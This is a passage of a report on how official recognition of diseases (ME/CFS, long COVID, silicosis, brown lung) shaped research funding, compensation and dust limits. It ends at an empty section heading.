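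The 7 per cent is approximate, partly because the burden estimate is uncertain. ME Research UK, a charity, points out that all the evidence on DALYs for ME/CFS comes from three American studies, two of them by Jason and his colleagues. The estimates also depend heavily on how many people have the disease, and the high and low figures for the United States differ threefold.

The second doubt is about the line relating funding to burden, which predicts NIH spending only loosely. *Exploring static and dynamic relationships between burden of disease and research funding* compares 38 disease categories and finds that burden explains about 31 per cent of the variation in NIH funding for 2017. Many diseases are therefore well above or below the line for other reasons, such as how promising the science looks or how hard patients campaign. Even allowing for these doubts, the shortfall is large. If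 funding rose in proportion to burden and the true burden were half the estimate, the ratio would be 14 per cent, and the disease would still be badly underfunded.

### The missing chronic fatigue money

Some of the money Congress intended for chronic fatigue syndrome went elsewhere. For fiscal years 1995 to 1998, congressional committees recommended that CDC spend $23.4 million on the illness. The Seattle Times' *Audit* (1999) reported that William Reeves, who was responsible for CDC's research on the illness, alleged in 1998 that the agency was diverting the funds. CDC then asked its parent department's inspector general to investigate.

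CDC had charged almost $22.7 million to the programme over the four years. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Costs Charged to the Chronic Fatigue Syndrome Program* (1999) accepted only $9.8 million of this, or 43 per cent. CDC had spent another $8.8 million on unrelated activities, and it had too little documentation for the auditors to judge the remaining $4.1 million, all of it overheads.

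On 30 September 1996, the last day of the fiscal year, CDC moved $1.65 million in costs from its measles and polio sections to the chronic fatigue account. Scientists in both sections told the auditors that their work had nothing to do with the syndrome. The auditors accepted such transfers if the scientists involved agreed that the research was even potentially relevant.

The official who transferred the costs generally justified it as a way to keep other programmes sufficiently funded. CDC dropped a study of adolescents with chronic fatigue syndrome and failed to hire the neuroendocrinologist a House committee had requested. In internal letters, CDC blamed a "lack of available funds", although more than $850,000 of the 1998 budget never reached the chronic fatigue syndrome programme.

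CDC argued that the auditors should have accepted the overheads, and the auditors agreed that some of the $4.1 million was probably legitimate. CDC's director, Jeffrey Koplan, said the $8.8 million had gone to "extremely important disease areas" and that no law had required the agency to spend it on chronic fatigue syndrome. He later apologised and promised a "reinvigorated effort", according to the Las Vegas Sun's *Nevada senator calls for criminal investigation*.

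Koplan was right that CDC had no legal duty to spend the money budgeted for chronic fatigue syndrome on that illness, and that was much of the problem. By 1995 the illness had a name, a case definition and a figure in the budget, but a manager who was short of funds for measles could still take money from chronic fatigue research until someone inside the agency complained.

By then the federal government already had an advisory committee on chronic fatigue syndrome. CDC ran an awareness campaign in 2006, and in 2014 the government paid $1 million for an expert report. *Advances in ME/CFS* recounts that the experts found the federal response deficient. This fits the pessimistic view that official recognition can replace action, though the committee and the campaign may have helped some patients get a diagnosis.

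### How patients named long COVID

In February 2020, experts from WHO and China reported that people with mild COVID typically recovered in about two weeks. Many did not, and in the spring they began to find one another online. According to McCorkell, Assaf and colleagues (2021), in *Patient-Led Research Collaborative*, a *New York Times* article on 13 April brought thousands of people to one support group. On 11 May an all-patient team published a survey that listed more than 50 lasting symptoms and put the chance of full recovery by day 50 below 20 per cent. The survey was weak evidence of how common long illness was, since people who recover quickly have less reason to join such groups, but it showed doctors what the illness was like when there were no journal articles about it.

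Callard and Perego (2021), in *How and why patients made Long Covid*, trace the name to a tweet on 20 May in which Elisa Perego, an archaeologist who had fallen ill in northern Italy, used the hashtag #LongCovid. On 7 July a BBC interviewer spoke of "this Long Covid, as they call it", and a month later British members of parliament were using the term without explanation. In May a senior WHO official had seen "very little evidence" of persistent illness, but on 21 August the organisation's director-general met patient advocates from around the world. Callard and Perego have long COVID and helped to establish the term, so they have a personal interest in this history, but most of their dates come from broadcasts and articles that anyone can check.

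"How and why patients made Long Covid" describes long COVID as probably the first illness identified by patients who found one another on social media. It went from a hashtag to an ICD code in about four months, whereas veterans' advocates needed eight years to get from "post-Vietnam syndrome" to an entry in the DSM.

### Which came first, the code or the money?

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 May 2020 | Perego uses #LongCovid |
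| 21 August 2020 | WHO's director-general meets patients |
| September 2020 | WHO creates an emergency ICD code for "post COVID-19 condition" |
| December 2020 | Congress appropriates about $1.15 billion for research |
| 1 October 2021 | The US diagnosis code takes effect |
| October 2021 | WHO publishes a clinical case definition |

Congress funded long COVID research about nine months before American doctors had a code for the condition, so research funding does not require a national diagnosis code. There was also no agreed case definition at the time, although having one seems to have mattered for research on complex PTSD. With enough money, researchers can develop a definition during their research.

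WHO's code came about three months before the appropriation, so the order of events does not show that an official entry is unnecessary. The code may have made the condition look more legitimate to members of Congress. However, the news coverage, the patients' campaign and WHO's meeting with patients all came before any code, and seem a more likely cause of the vote.

The ICD had listed "postviral fatigue syndrome" together with ME long before the pandemic, and doctors could have given many of the new patients that diagnosis. Callard and Perego note that patients were under pressure to accept such existing terms, and that many preferred "long COVID" because it left the cause open. The new name also tied their illness to an emergency on which governments were already spending heavily. Under the old name, they might well have had to compete for a few million dollars of funding a year.

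### From observation to treatment trials

NIH used the appropriation to set up a programme called RECOVER. Patients soon complained that it spent most of its money following people with long COVID and too little testing treatments. The programme's defenders answered that researchers had to learn what the condition was before they could design good trials. That argument is reasonable for an illness with dozens of symptoms and no agreed definition, but it is weaker for testing drugs that doctors were already trying in similar illnesses. The first RECOVER trials began in 2023, more than two years after Congress approved the money.

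In September 2025 a newer branch of the programme, RECOVER-TLC (Treating Long COVID), announced three more trials. None was enrolling patients in early November 2026, when Ladyzhets interviewed Joseph Breen, one of the branch's leaders, for *NIH officials discuss agency's Long COVID clinical trials, respond to critiques* (2026). Breen said the reasons for the delay differed between trials. One will test low-dose naltrexone, an existing drug, in children and young adults, and the team had to develop a dissolvable form because the youngest participants could not take the adult version. Regulators had cleared that trial, and the day after the interview they cleared a second, which will test a nerve-block procedure. Officials hoped to begin enrolment by the end of the year. They had funds for further trials but had not decided which treatments to test.

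RECOVER's laboratory research is moving in the direction critics wanted. Its next phase will focus on discoveries that can "more immediately inform" diagnosis, prevention and treatment (RECOVER, 2026). Some money for trials now comes from outside NIH. In August 2026, researchers announced a separate trials programme with an initial $8 million from the Department of Defense (Ladyzhets, 2026, *Department of Defense funds $8 million grant for Long COVID trials*).

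### A code without a constituency

Congress meant the $1.15 billion to last four years. That is about $290 million a year, some 22 times what NIH now spends on ME/CFS. One explanation is that the people with a stake in long COVID had enough standing to make officials respond.

ME/CFS patients had organisations and some allies in Congress, and they had been campaigning for decades, but they had fewer supporters within medicine than long COVID patients did, and many doctors thought their illness was psychological. Long COVID struck large numbers of doctors and nurses at once. Rushforth, Ladds and colleagues (2021) interviewed 114 British patients for *Long Covid*, and 45 of them were healthcare professionals. The researchers chose whom to interview, so this is not the share among all patients, but it gives an idea of who was available to speak. Paul Garner, a professor of infectious diseases,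 described seven weeks of illness in the *British Medical Journal*, and patients took the article to their appointments as proof that their symptoms were real. Callard and Perego observe that patients with professional standing often found it easier to reach officials.

The funding gap has other possible explanations. Long COVID has a known trigger, which gives researchers a starting point. It also affected millions of people within a few months, during a crisis in which Congress was passing very large spending bills. Even a small campaign might have had a better chance in those conditions than a strong one had in 1995. The two illnesses differ in too many ways for anyone to say how much of the gap is due to the constituency.

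Long COVID and ME/CFS overlap, so two people can have the same symptoms and both meet the criteria for ME/CFS, even if one fell ill after COVID and the other after glandular fever. The first can count as a long COVID patient in a well-funded programme, while the second depends mostly on the much smaller ME/CFS budget. This gap comes from the name and the politics attached to the infection, not from differences in symptoms or severity, although COVID science has also had far more investment.

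The ICD code explains little of this difference in funding. ME had a code for fifty years but received little money, while long COVID received a great deal before it had an American code. A code also does not oblige a government to help patients. Australia, for example, still does not recognise ME/CFS as a disability, according to *Sustained illness burden over time among Australians with myalgic encephalomyelitis/chronic fatigue syndrome* (Weigel, Eaton-Fitch and colleagues, 2025).

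Long COVID's advantage may not last. Senator Bernie Sanders and others have proposed bills to increase its funding, but Congress had passed none of them by August 2026, almost five years after the American code took effect. By then advocates for both illnesses were focusing on the annual budget, which Congress is legally required to pass. Ladyzhets (2026) reported in *Congress's 2027 budget could include new funding for Long COVID and ME* that a Senate committee was considering $50 million for ME/CFS research. That would be nearly four times what NIH now spends, but only about a quarter of the $188 million that Mirin and his colleagues had first estimated. Laurie Jones, who runs the campaign group MEAction, expects it to be "less of a battle" to keep a programme's money in the budget once it has been included for one year.

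## Silicosis: how a narrow definition limited who was counted

Silicosis has a known cause and leaves lung scars that show on an X-ray, so officials had less excuse for neglecting it than they had with chronic fatigue syndrome, which has no agreed cause or diagnostic test. People get silicosis by breathing fine dust of silica, the mineral in sand, quartz and many hard rocks. The scarring is permanent and often spreads after exposure ends. Doctors can't cure the disease, but employers can prevent it by keeping the dust out of the air. Governments have paid compensation for it since 1911, yet for much of that time official definitions left out many of the people it harmed.

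### One disease under many names

In the nineteenth century, Sheffield cutlers died of "grinders' rot", ceramics workers of "potters' rot" and Cornish tin miners of "miners' phthisis". (Phthisis was a general word for wasting diseases of the chest, including tuberculosis.) Kurt Kayserili and Akgün (2026) argue in *Silicosis history* that having so many names made the hazard hard to regulate. A potter and a grinder had little reason to think they had the same illness, and nobody could add up the cases across trades.

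The pathologist Achille Visconti introduced the name "silicosis" in 1870, after an autopsy in Milan. He took it from *silex*, the Latin word for flint. Because the name identified the cause, a doctor could attribute a death to a particular dust, an official could count such deaths in every trade, and a legislature could make employers pay for them.

No government did so for another forty years, and the name probably did not prompt the first one to act. The physiologist John Haldane had studied miners in the Cornish district of Redruth, many of whom also worked in South Africa's gold mines. Of 142 men there who had drilled by machine all their working lives, 133 had died of respiratory disease, and the average age at death was 37. *Miners, silica and disability* (McIvor, 2015) attributes the first official inquiry in the Transvaal, the centre of South African gold mining, to findings like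 these and to political pressure from Britain. The laws that followed, the Miners' Phthisis Acts, made South Africa the first country to compensate silicosis, and they used the old trade name for the disease.

### Who received the money in South Africa

South Africa's act of 1911 let a board make small payments at its discretion. A fuller act in 1912 gave miners a right to compensation, but defined a miner as a person of European descent who worked underground. A white miner in the later stage of the disease could receive up to £400, and a Black labourer in the same stage up to £50. When a man died of the disease before claiming, his dependants were due £400 if he was white and £10 if he was Black.

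The International Labour Office's *Silicosis* (1930), the record of a conference in Johannesburg, shows that by 1929 the compensation scheme had cost £11.2 million for "miners (excluding natives)", nearly all of them white, and £0.7 million for Black labourers. Black workers made up about nine-tenths of the workforce and received about 6 per cent of the money. Kurt Kayserili and Akgün put the white share lower, at 85 per cent of about £15 million, but the conference figures come from the compensation board's own accounts.

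The law also gave mine owners a reason to reduce dust. From 1919, 35 per cent of the levy that paid for compensation depended on each mine's silicosis rate, and in 1925 Parliament raised this to 50 per cent. A lawyer for the mine owners told the conference that a recent recruit could now expect to work underground for about 23 years, compared with seven or eight in the past. But the mines had also begun to reject all but the fittest applicants, so the longer careers may not show that listing the disease led to prevention. Anthony Mavrogordato, a South African researcher, thought the mines were causing as much early silicosis as before, but after thirteen years' work instead of eight or nine. Even A. J. Orenstein, the doctor in charge of sanitation at a large mining group, was not convinced that the statistics showed a reduction.

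Any benefit from the levy was probably smaller for Black miners than for white miners, because Black miners' illness cost the mines so little. Official counts of cases among Black miners were also unreliable. Recorded cases rose after a 1925 law improved their medical examinations, and the officials who compiled the figures attributed much of the increase to better detection.

### What the Johannesburg conference defined

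Stoneworkers' unions had been asking the International Labour Office (ILO), a League of Nations body, to add silicosis to its list of diseases for which workers should be compensated. In 1928 the ILO's experts advised it to wait, because doctors could not yet diagnose the disease precisely or measure how far it disabled a worker. Orenstein suggested an international conference. The Transvaal Chamber of Mines, the mine owners' association, helped pay for it, and its staff served as the secretariat.

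Ten of the 24 members were South African, including Orenstein, the Chamber's technical adviser, and the chief medical officer of the agency that recruited Black miners. No union had a delegate. McIvor recounts that the organisers had asked for Edgar Collis, a British specialist who doubted that coal dust was harmless, but the British government sent its own civil servants and committee members instead.

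Orenstein drafted the medical definition with an American and a British colleague. According to their report, cells that engulf dust first collect around the smallest airways and in the lung's lymphatic tissue. Fibrous tissue then forms among them and hardens into nodules, which grow and merge. The conference decided that the collections of dusty cells "do not constitute the disease silicosis" and that the disease began only when fibrous tissue formed.

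To diagnose silicosis, a doctor had to consider the patient's work history, symptoms and X-ray. In the first stage a man might have no symptoms, but his X-ray had to show the separate small shadows that indicate nodules. In the second stage the shadows were larger and more numerous, and he had definitely lost some capacity for work. The third stage usually involved massive scarring, and he could do little or no work.

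X-rays became central because the symptoms were poor evidence. Breathlessness and a cough could equally come from bronchitis or tuberculosis, and a board deciding a claim needed evidence a second doctor could check. South Africa's medical bureau already had a standard method. It placed the X-ray tube 48 inches from the film, set the exposure by the depth of the man's chest, and compared its diagnoses with autopsies. In *Silicosis*, Nixon (1931) told British doctors that radiography was the most important aid in diagnosing this kind of scarring.

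Several harms fell outside the definition. The conference thought there was too little evidence to say what coal or marble dust did to human lungs, and it left each country to decide whether to compensate diseases from other dusts. It recognised asbestosis, but as a separate disease. The report noted in a single sentence that nobody had presented evidence that silica affected the kidneys. Researchers have since linked silica to chronic kidney disease, autoimmune disease and lung cancer.

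Doctors also disagreed about whether "acute" silicosis, which killed people very quickly, was a distinct disease. They had seen cases before 1930, but the argument continued after that year's Johannesburg conference, according to *"Acute" silicosis at the 1930 Johannesburg Conference on silicosis* (Blanc, 2015). In 1930 and 1931, workers at Hawk's Nest in West Virginia, most of them Black migrants, drilled a tunnel through rock extremely rich in silica, often without water to keep the dust down. The company admitted to 109 deaths, while a later memorial count came to about 764. Kurt Kayserili and Akgün attribute the deaths to acute silicosis.

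### Was the disease truncated?

Rosental (2015), in *Truncating a disease*, argues that the 1930 Johannesburg conference reduced the many hazards of silica to one disease. Cavalin, Catinon and colleagues (2015), in *From the definition of silicosis at the 1930 Johannesburg conference*, also argue that economic pressure shaped the medical content of the definition. Employers had a motive to keep the definition narrow because they were liable for whatever it included, and men who worked for them helped to write it.

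One delegate, Giovanni Loriga, Italy's chief medical inspector of factories, objected at the time that the disease developed continuously and that pathologists could not properly divide it into sharp stages. If officials needed an arbitrary legal limit, he argued, it belonged in the conference's report on compensation. A compensation board has to draw a line somewhere, but if doctors use the same line to define the disease, they have no diagnosis to record for someone whose lung damage falls just below it.

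There is also a good case for a strict standard. The conference's own radiologist, W. Steuart, reported that healthy adults who had breathed ordinary smoke and dust often had slightly heavier shadows on their X-rays. If such shadows had been enough for a diagnosis, many people who had never been down a mine would have been diagnosed with silicosis. Kurt Kayserili and Akgün write that the conference limited the disease to cases that looked advanced on an X-ray. This slightly overstates how strict the definition was, because a man could meet it before he felt ill.

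An early diagnosis could also harm the worker. A South African miner in the first stage of silicosis received £401 on average, but he had to leave underground work within three months or lose his right to any later increase, and there were few other jobs. British employers dismissed men whom a medical panel had certified, and in 1936 a Swansea doctor reported that this made most miners reluctant to be examined. A looser definition would have brought more miners compensation, but it might also have put more of them out of work.

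The conference did establish that silicosis was a distinct disease and not a form of tuberculosis, which even its critics regard as a major step. It also led to a 1934 ILO convention that recognised silicosis as an occupational disease. *The pathologist's view of silicosis in 1930 and in 2015* (Kambouchner and Bernaudin, 2015) calls the conference a turning point.

Requiring nodules on an X-ray therefore seems defensible for a disease that doctors easily confused with others. The conference also did little about the workers it had hardly studied, which is harder to defend. When a British delegate asked about Black miners, Orenstein replied that they had relatively little silicosis because the Black workforce turned over completely every year. Another doctor claimed that Black miners "did not breathe through their mouths" and so filtered the air better. But the chairman said that Black and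 white miners were about equally likely to get the disease under similar conditions.

Later autopsies suggest how much this mattered. *Occupational respiratory diseases in the South African mining industry* (Nelson, 2013) reports that between 1975 and 2007 the share of gold miners with silicosis at autopsy rose from 3 to 32 per cent among Black men, and from 18 to 22 per cent among white men. Much of the increase among Black miners was probably real, because men were spending longer in the mines. *Mining Migrant Worker Recruitment Policy and the Production of a Silicosis Epidemic* (Ehrlich, Barker and colleagues, 2023) analysed the contracts of 300,774 workers at one company. The average total service of men leaving rose from about four years in the 1970s and early 1980s to over twenty by 2013, because the mines had started to keep experienced workers.

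Short contracts may therefore have protected earlier generations somewhat, as Orenstein supposed. But the early figure of 3 per cent is probably also too low. Historians cited by Ehrlich and colleagues argue that the disease had always been common among Black miners, and that mine doctors examined them hastily and sent sick men home without following them up. Autopsies were rarely available for those men. In 2019 a South African court approved a settlement of about five billion rand for miners with silicosis or tuberculosis who had worked since 1965.

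### British coal miners and the silica rule

Britain began compensating workers for silicosis in 1918, but only in certain factory trades, such as pottery and tool grinding. A 1928 scheme extended cover to miners who had drilled rock containing at least 50 per cent silica, but only if they had died or were permanently unable to work. A sick miner therefore had to prove how much silica was in rock he might have drilled years earlier.

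In March 1930 the minister, J. R. Clynes, told the House of Commons that nobody had yet brought him a case of hardship caused by the rule. Another member then pointed out that no claim from the anthracite district of South Wales had succeeded, because nobody could prove the 50 per cent (Hansard, 1930). Claiming was also expensive. According to Nixon, a worker had to deposit 30 shillings to be examined by the medical board. If the regional medical officer had refused him a certificate, he needed £8 to appeal, and he got most of it back if he won.

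The government widened the scheme in the early 1930s to cover partial disability and more underground workers, but claimants still had to prove exposure to silica. Certified cases rose steeply, especially in South Wales, but officials refused many coal miners because silicosis "was not the disease they had", in the words of Glamorgan Archives' *The Deadly Dust*.

The officials were often right about the diagnosis. Many of these men had what doctors now call coal workers' pneumoconiosis, which comes from coal dust itself. According to *The impact of coal mine dust characteristics on pathways to respiratory harm*, a doctor described its effects on the lungs in 1831, but for most of the following century doctors mistook it for a kind of silicosis. Haldane, whose research had exposed the danger to tin miners, insisted that coal dust was harmless. Perchard and Gildart show in *Buying brains and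 experts* that coal owners used his opinion to avoid both paying compensation and investing in their mines. At Johannesburg, a German delegate had already cited research in German mines to reject the related idea that coal dust protected miners against silica.

In 1936 Britain's Medical Research Council began investigating what its committee called "disease x". All four British delegates to Johannesburg were on the committee, but this time the investigators asked the miners' unions for evidence. Their survey of South Wales led to a compensation scheme for coal miners in 1943 that did not depend on silica. Between 1933 and 1948, 17,000 Welsh miners left underground work because of pneumoconiosis or silicosis.

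The old rule had required coal miners to prove exposure to silica. After the war, researchers at the National Coal Board compared more than 30,000 X-rays of miners with measurements of the dust the miners had breathed, hoping to find out which component caused the disease. The total amount of fine dust predicted disease better than silica or any other single component, according to *A short history of the toxicology of inhaled particles*.

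Unions, employers and the government used the results to agree on a limit of 7 milligrams of fine dust per cubic metre of air. The entry came before both the research and the limit, which fits the hopeful view of listing. But the state had taken over the mines in 1947, removing the owners who had resisted change, so the research and the limit can't be attributed to recognition alone.

Until 1943, the narrow definition of silicosis protected coal owners. To defeat a claim, they only had to show that the miner had a different illness, not that he was healthy or that their mine was safe. Refused claims were also left out of the count of silicosis cases, so the official figures understated the harm that might have led someone to question the definition. A narrow legal definition of an AI "incident" could protect a developer in much the same way.

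### Lung tests "corrected" for occupation

Even after the disease was recognized, doctors could miss it. One test uses a spirometer, which measures how much air a person can breathe out. Doctors compare the result with what is normal for similar people, so whether it looks abnormal depends on who counts as similar. McGuire (2024), in *Relational Disability and Invisible Illness in Industrial Britain*, reports that doctors adjusted the results for occupation and therefore repeatedly failed to identify pneumoconiosis in coal miners.

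A test that compares a miner's lung capacity with other miners' detects less of the damage as it becomes more widespread. Suppose a healthy man of a certain age and height can breathe out 4.0 litres, but dust has damaged so many miners that their average is 3.4. A miner who breathes out 3.2 litres has 80 per cent of a healthy man's capacity, which suggests a problem, but 94 per cent of the average miner's, which looks almost normal.

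There was some reason for the adjustment, since mining attracted strong men, and a miner who started with unusually large lungs could lose a good deal of capacity and still match the general population. But then the right comparison is with miners who have not breathed much dust. McGuire's *'X-rays don't tell lies'* describes how much the Medical Research Council relied on standardised instruments as proof of objectivity. Even when a spirometer measures a man's breath accurately, somebody has to choose the group to compare him with.

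### Why silicosis came back

By the late twentieth century, doctors in rich countries thought of silicosis as a fading disease of old miners. Regulators had also tightened their limits on dust, and in 2016 the United States set a limit of 50 micrograms of fine silica per cubic metre of air, averaged over an eight-hour shift. By then silicosis was killing young people in two new trades.

The first was sandblasting jeans to make them look worn. After European countries restricted the practice, it spread to small, badly ventilated workshops in Turkey, where many of the workers were unregistered and some were teenagers. Doctors reported the first two cases in 2005, which were difficult to diagnose because the occupation was unfamiliar. Few people in Turkey understood the danger until a television broadcast in 2007. A 2008 study found silicosis in 53 per cent of former sandblasters, who had worked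 for only about three years on average. Doctors followed some of them for four years after they stopped, and the disease progressed in 96 per cent of that group.

The second was cutting engineered stone, a kitchen worktop material made of crushed stone and resin. The material is often more than 90 per cent silica. Doctors in Israel described a cluster of severe cases in 2012, and others soon appeared in Spain, Australia and the United States. Many of the workers were under 35, and some needed lung transplants.

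Kurt Kayserili and Akgün blame economic inequality. They argue that when a rich country bans a dangerous process, the work moves to a poorer country or a less regulated industry. Turkey banned silica sandblasting in 2009, and the work moved to places with weaker rules, notably Bangladesh. Their argument fits engineered stone less well, since that epidemic began in rich countries with a new product. They acknowledge this, and point out that many of the workers there were immigrants with little power to refuse the work.

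How governments had recognised silicosis probably contributed too. British schemes named particular industries and processes, and coal, cotton and asbestos dust each had to be recognised separately. When a new trade appears, nobody has listed it or set up medical examinations for its workers, and their doctors may not think to ask about silica. The X-ray classification that grew out of Johannesburg was also designed for the slow form of the disease, and specialists still disagree about how well it captures the faster forms seen in young workers.

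A general limit on dust can apply to any workplace, so it avoids the problem of listing trades, but someone has to enforce it. California has confirmed most of its cases among stone workers in the last few years, well after the 2016 US limit. This suggests that a legal limit was not enough to protect people in small fabrication shops. The rise doesn't show that the limit is useless, because some of those workers must have breathed the dust before it took effect, and California looks harder for the disease than other states do.

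In July 2024 Australia became the first country to ban engineered stone, after its regulators concluded that nobody had demonstrated a safe level of silica in the product. The ban covers stone containing 1 per cent silica or more. Manufacturers maintain that engineered stone is safe if workers handle it correctly, and those in other countries are now selling "low-silica" versions, whose long-term safety nobody has established.

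## Brown lung: recognised in Britain decades before the United States

Byssinosis, or brown lung, is a disease that textile workers get from breathing cotton, flax or hemp dust. Britain began compensating cotton workers for it in 1941. In the United States, North Carolina, a cotton state, did so only in 1971, and the federal government did not set a strict limit on cotton dust until 1978. Workers in both countries handled the same fibre and had the same disease, so the gap of thirty years or more offers a test of whether listing a disease leads employers to prevent it. If it does, British mills should have become safe first.

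### Chest tightness on Mondays

In the early stages of brown lung, a worker feels tightness in the chest and shortness of breath on the first day back after a weekend. The symptoms soon pass, then return the next Monday. In time the tightness spreads to other days, and some workers end up permanently breathless. By then the disease looks like emphysema or chronic bronchitis, and doctors most often diagnose it as one of those, according to Freemark's *Brown Lung Blues* (1977).

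Chest X-rays don't identify brown lung, so doctors have to ask workers whether their chests feel tight on Mondays, when they return to work. The British physician Richard Schilling made a scale from the answers. Grade ½ means occasional tightness on the first day of the working week, grade 1 means tightness on that day every week, and grade 2 means tightness on other days as well. Grade 3 means the same symptoms as grade 2, with permanent incapacity.

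A breathing test gives some independent evidence. The doctor measures how much air the worker can blow out in one second, before and after six hours in the dust on the first day of the week. *The Status of Byssinosis in the United States* (1971), the summary of a conference in North Carolina, recommended treating anyone with a repeatable fall of 10 per cent as a case, even without symptoms. The organisers also accepted that a worker with symptoms could have byssinosis without this fall, so the diagnosis still depended heavily on the questions.

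### Britain compensates men first

Doctors had described the Monday chest tightness of brown lung by 1845. The Lancashire cotton unions campaigned about dust for over 70 years, starting before the First World War (Tweedale and Bowden, *Mondays without dread*, 2003). In August 1940 the Home Secretary told Parliament that employers and unions had largely accepted a compensation scheme (Hansard, 1940).

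The bill that followed covered only the last stage of the disease. According to its title in Hansard, it applied to "male workmen" who had died of byssinosis or become totally and permanently unable to work. A minister told the House of Lords that the disease came after at least twenty years in dusty jobs (Hansard), although some workers feel the first symptoms within weeks.

It also left out women, who made up most of the workforce. McGuire reports that the government gave no reason. The historians Sue Bowden and Geoffrey Tweedale suspect that ministers wanted to save money and direct it to the "strippers and grinders" who maintained the carding machines, which comb raw cotton into strands. Those workers were unionised men whose work was essential to the industry.

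Women could claim by 1952, when a new scheme contributed to the support of claimants' wives but not their husbands. In 1974, on IIAC's advice, the government made spinners, winders and beamers, who handle the cotton after carding, eligible too. It also cut the qualifying period from ten years to five and stopped requiring permanent disablement, so that people at Schilling's grade 2 could qualify (Hansard, 1974). Bowden and Tweedale (2003), in *Poisoned by the Fluff*, blame much of the delay on the government's reluctance to add costs to a declining industry.

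Even workers in eligible jobs could be refused benefit. Fred Mills of Oldham worked in a cotton mill for 47 years, 37 of them in the card room, one of the dustiest parts. A medical board refused him benefit because it thought he had bronchitis. He died eighteen months later, and an inquest found that byssinosis had killed him, an MP told the House of Commons (Hansard, 1965).

Mill workers, most of them women, called the early symptoms "that Monday feeling". By the 1970s and 1980s, McGuire writes, claimants had to prove a history of it. The rule had some justification, because Lancashire's air was dirty, many cotton workers smoked, and Monday tightness was the best way to tell byssinosis from ordinary bronchitis. But many workers didn't see a doctor until the disease was well advanced, when their breathlessness no longer varied through the week. Irregular shifts could also hide the pattern.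 The test was therefore least reliable for some of the sickest claimants, unless a doctor had recorded their Monday symptoms years earlier.

### What happened in Lancashire after 1941

Some prevention came before compensation. Introducing the bill in the Commons, the Home Office minister said byssinosis had already become markedly less common in the twenty years since mills began installing exhaust ventilation, according to Hansard's *Workmen's Compensation and Benefit*. He gave no figures, and there was no official count to check his claim against because workers were not yet compensated for the disease.

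The 1941 scheme paid sick workers but set no limit on dust. In 1960, British researchers were still finding enough byssinosis to study how it varied with dust levels. They reported that fewer than 5 per cent of workers had it where the air held less than 1 milligram of dust per cubic metre. American officials later set their own limit at 1 milligram. After 1975, British workers dissatisfied with state benefits regularly sued employers. Most of the lawsuits ended in settlements, which Bowden and Tweedale take as a sign that industry and government had failed to control the dust.

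The clearest fall in byssinotic symptoms came after the 1960s. Cinkotai, Seaborn and colleagues, in *Recent Trends in the Prevalence of Byssinotic Symptoms*, surveyed 31 Lancashire textile factories and found symptoms in 182 of 4,656 workers (3.9 per cent), a marked decline since the last comprehensive surveys in that decade. *Lung function, bronchial reactivity, atopic status, and dust exposure*, by Fishwick, Fletcher and colleagues, reported byssinosis in 23 of 645 Lancashire mill workers (3.6 per cent).

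It is hard to credit compensation with this decline. Cinkotai and colleagues found that dust levels had not fallen to match, but that airborne bacteria had vanished from all but three of the factories. That fits later experiments by NIOSH, the US government's research institute for workplace health, in which workers' loss of lung function rose with the amount of endotoxin, a substance released from bacterial cells, and not with dust. British workers may have become healthier because the cotton was cleaner. Britain also adopted its own dust standards at some point, so the later surveys don't show what compensation would have achieved alone.

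Surveys of current staff also miss people who left because they were ill. Hodgson and Jones (1990), in *Mortality of workers in the British cotton industry in 1968-1984*, followed 3,458 cotton workers and found that fewer died than expected, especially among those with long service, probably because healthier workers stayed in the job. Among workers who had reported byssinosis symptoms at the start, deaths from respiratory disease were slightly above average and increased with length of service.

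### "Hardly known" in America

In 1947, six years after Britain began paying compensation, the US Public Health Service reported that serious dust disease was hardly known among American cotton workers. Mill owners often kept researchers out, and nobody completed a serious American survey until 1967, according to Freemark, a doctor who campaigned for the workers.

Levenstein, DeLaurier and Dunn (2002), in *The Cotton Dust Papers*, argue that the United States could have recognised byssinosis much sooner, because a great deal was known about it by the 1930s. They describe three occasions between the 1930s and the 1960s when evidence pointed to the disease in American mills but was not followed up. They think the mill owners' economic and political power shaped what health investigators did.

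Doctors' habits also contributed. The 1970 conference blamed the lack of recognition on a failure to ask workers about their jobs and their symptoms on Mondays. By then, three American surveys that included these questions had found byssinosis in 25 to 30 per cent of workers in carding areas. Freemark and other health workers later ran screening clinics for about 280 current and retired textile workers and identified 120 cases, only two of which a doctor had previously diagnosed. These results show a serious failure of diagnosis, but they don't show how common the disease was, because people with breathing trouble were more likely to attend.

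Employers sometimes knew more about their workers' illnesses than the workers did. In 1971 the textile company Burlington Industries surveyed 10,133 employees exposed to cotton dust. Its medical director, Harold Imbus, signed a document stating that one of them, Linnie Mae Bass, had irreversible byssinosis, but told her only that her breathing was abnormally low and that there was "some question of the dust". Her breathing capacity fell from 51 per cent of normal at that time to 41 per cent by 1975, when she left the mill disabled. At her compensation hearing, a lawyer asked Imbus why he had not told her the diagnosis. According to the magazine Southern Exposure, he replied, "Because that word was not known then nor was brown lung."

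The word was in Imbus's document, and he also said he relied on outside consultants to make the diagnosis. But Bass did not know the word, and without a name for her illness she had little reason to think she could make a claim. Liberty Mutual, which insured most of the industry, had measured the dust in Burlington's mills for the survey. Its president said it was not the insurer's place to give the results to the workers.

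### From a compensation law to a dust limit

North Carolina's 1971 law let textile workers claim compensation for brown lung, but by 1977 only 38 people had received benefits, all of them retired. Workers had to notify their employer within 30 days of learning the diagnosis, and many feared losing their jobs.

In 1975 disabled mill workers founded the Carolina Brown Lung Association, which soon had ten chapters. It told workers about the disease, helped them with claims and pressed for cleaner mills. Bass became president of her local chapter. The association claimed that fewer than a dozen of the 150 cases filed in North Carolina since 1975 had been settled.

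A federal limit on cotton dust already existed. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 had created an agency, OSHA, to set and enforce workplace standards, and its limit was the 1 milligram taken from the British research. Inspectors rarely checked whether mills met it. By August 1975 they had visited only 17 of South Carolina's 124 textile mills, and 14 of the 17 were over the limit. In North Carolina, the average fine for a safety or health violation that year was $34, so a mill owner could save money by ignoring the limit.

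NIOSH recommended a limit of 0.2 milligrams in 1974. The old limit was five times as high, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the old one included lint, which does not cause the disease, while the newer American sampling device was designed to collect fine dust without it. OSHA announced plans for a new standard in December 1974. About fifty members of the Brown Lung Association testified at its hearings in April 1977, some in wheelchairs or on oxygen.

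OSHA issued the standard in June 1978. It set dust limits that varied with the type of work, and required employers to measure dust, test workers' breathing and move affected workers to less dusty areas. The industry had four years to comply and had to supply respirators in the meantime. Manufacturers sued, arguing that OSHA had to show that the benefits justified the costs. In *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld the dust limits. It held that Congress had already weighed costs against benefits when it told OSHA to protect workers' health as far as feasible.

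### How much the standard changed

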